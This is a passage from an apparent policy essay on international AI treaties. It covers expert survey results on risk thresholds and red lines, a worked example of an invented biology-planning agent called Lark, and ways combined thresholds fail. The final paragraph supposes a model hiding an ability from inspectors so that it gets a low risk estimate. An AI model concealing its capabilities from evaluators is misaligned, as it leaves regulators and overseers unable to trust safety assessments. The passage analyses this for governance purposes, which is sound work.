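The respondents liked the idea of mixing thresholds, but they most clearly supported using a probability as a warning. The statement on further examination had the third-highest mean in the survey. Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds was much less popular, although Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have read this statement in different ways. People in the private sector averaged −0.08 on a similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while everyone else averaged 0.70.

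Respondents rated the statement that risk thresholds should *not* be part of a strict rule, so the mean of 0.00 shows that they were split or undecided, not that they rejected strict rules. The statement also combined a claim about estimates with a conclusion about rules, and somebody could accept one without the other.

The respondents favoured stronger responses for red lines than for other thresholds. If a system crossed a red line, they wanted the company to pause and to tell its board (1.38), an independent public body (1.35) and the government (1.26). If it crossed a capability threshold, they preferred additional safeguards (1.23), with a pause only if the company couldn't provide adequate ones (0.83).

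Survey respondents also agreed with each part of the British system: a level above which risk is unacceptable (mean score 1.25), a level below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and a duty in between to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable (0.90). But their mean score was 0.02 on whether there should be two tiers of risk thresholds. Perhaps they wanted more tiers, or a separate set for each type of harm, which they supported (1.22). The difference may also reflect how the questions were worded.

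The survey provides little evidence of what rival governments would accept. Nearly a third of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, and none of those who agreed to be named listed a Chinese institution. The survey is also not entirely independent of the proposal to derive red lines from a probability ceiling, because Schuett co-wrote both papers and Anderljung was one of the respondents.

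### One system under a combined treaty

Suppose a treaty uses all three methods. It forbids systems that score above 60 on the laboratory-planning test, requires extra scrutiny above 42, and sets a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 a year for each system's chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people. A company wants to release Lark, an invented AI agent that plans experiments for drug developers.

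Lark scores 55 and violates none of the treaty's prohibitions, including one on copying itself without permission. But 55 is above the warning level, so outside evaluators run more tests. They find that Lark helps trained biologists far more than it helps the novices the drafters had in mind, and no prohibition covers help to trained biologists.

The assessors then estimate the remaining risk. Their central estimate is 1 in 200,000 a year, but they are only 90 percent confident that the true figure is between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 20,000. The ceiling is inside this range, so the verdict depends on which figure the treaty tells the regulator to use:

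| Rule | Figure to compare with 1 in 100,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Block Lark only if the assessors are 95 percent sure it is over the ceiling | 1 in 2 million | Release |
| Use the median | 1 in 200,000 | Release |
| Use the mean | About 1 in 75,000 | No release |
| Release Lark only if the assessors are 95 percent sure it is under the ceiling | 1 in 20,000 | No release |

The small chance of a very high risk raises the mean above the median. The calculation assumes that the assessors' uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On the same assumption, there is a 31 percent chance that Lark's true risk is over the ceiling.

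With uncertainty this wide, the rule for systems whose estimated range includes the ceiling matters more than most of the bargaining over the ceiling. The most lenient rule allows any system with a median estimate up to 1 in 10,000, and the strictest allows only those below 1 in 1 million. Lowering the ceiling from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000 would only halve the permitted risk, and a lenient clause about confidence levels could more than undo that.

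The company can make Lark safer. If selling only to vetted laboratories cuts the risk to a third, the mean falls to about 1 in 225,000 and Lark passes that rule. It still fails the strictest rule, which requires cutting the risk to a fifth.

It can also try to reduce the uncertainty. If more research narrows the range to a factor of three either side of the same central estimate, the mean falls to about 1 in 160,000, and Lark passes without any change. This rewards companies for learning about their systems, but unfortunately it equally rewards an assessor who exaggerates her confidence.

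The strictest rule fits best with the burden of proof that the IDAIS signatories and Russell would put on developers. But it might block nearly every advanced system until risk estimates improve. A British-style compromise would let the company sell Lark to vetted laboratories for a year while the evaluators keep testing it.

If the red lines alone were binding, Lark would be legal immediately. The experts would consider the evaluators' finding at their next review and might add a red line for systems that help trained biologists, but hundreds of laboratories might be using Lark by then.

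### How the combinations can fail

An official number can weaken a prohibition. Suppose a rival company has a system called Kestrel that scores 70, so the treaty forbids it. The company offers it only to twenty high-security laboratories, and its assessors estimate the risk at 1 in 1 million a year, a fifth of the central estimate for Lark. The company will ask why the regulator may approve Lark, the more dangerous system, but not Kestrel.

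The regulator can reply that the estimate might be wrong and that a thief could take Kestrel out of those laboratories. Both are good reasons for a prohibition, but they are hard to defend against a specific number, especially if Kestrel might cure a disease. The treaty could help her by barring official estimates for forbidden systems. The company could still publish its own estimates, but they would have no legal standing.

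When experts set the red lines from a probability ceiling, a lower risk estimate is supposed to loosen them. The change may just correct an earlier overestimate of the risk. But COSPAR's limits on contaminating Mars show that an estimate can depend heavily on one uncertain input, such as the chance that a microbe would grow there. The parties could let experts tighten a line whenever new evidence points to greater risk, but require a vote to loosen it.

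A prohibition can also obscure the number it is based on. In the example, the experts set the line where a single system would carry a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk, but fifty systems just below the line would together carry a risk of about 1 in 2,000 without anyone breaking a rule. To prevent this, the parties could publish the ceiling alongside the lines, with the assumed number of systems and attackers, and require the experts to recalculate when either number changes.

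A system that complies with a list of prohibitions may also seem safer than it is. Lark's developer could truthfully advertise that Lark crosses no international red line on AI, and most customers wouldn't ask about the remaining risk.

Finally, requiring two tests gives people more to dispute. Suppose each test wrongly fails 10 percent of safe systems and wrongly passes 10 percent of dangerous ones. If the errors are independent, a treaty that requires systems to pass both will block 19 percent of the safe systems but let through only 1 percent of the dangerous ones. Blocking the extra safe systems is probably justified when the danger is a pandemic, but the companies that built them will all have a reason to appeal.

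The two tests' errors probably won't be independent, either. Assessors rely partly on the inspectors' test results, so a model that hides an ability from the inspectors will tend to get a low risk estimate too. The share of dangerous systems that pass both tests could be close to 10 percent, and companies and governments could still contest either verdict. The second test won't add much protection unless the assessors have evidence of their own, such as records of how customers use similar systems.
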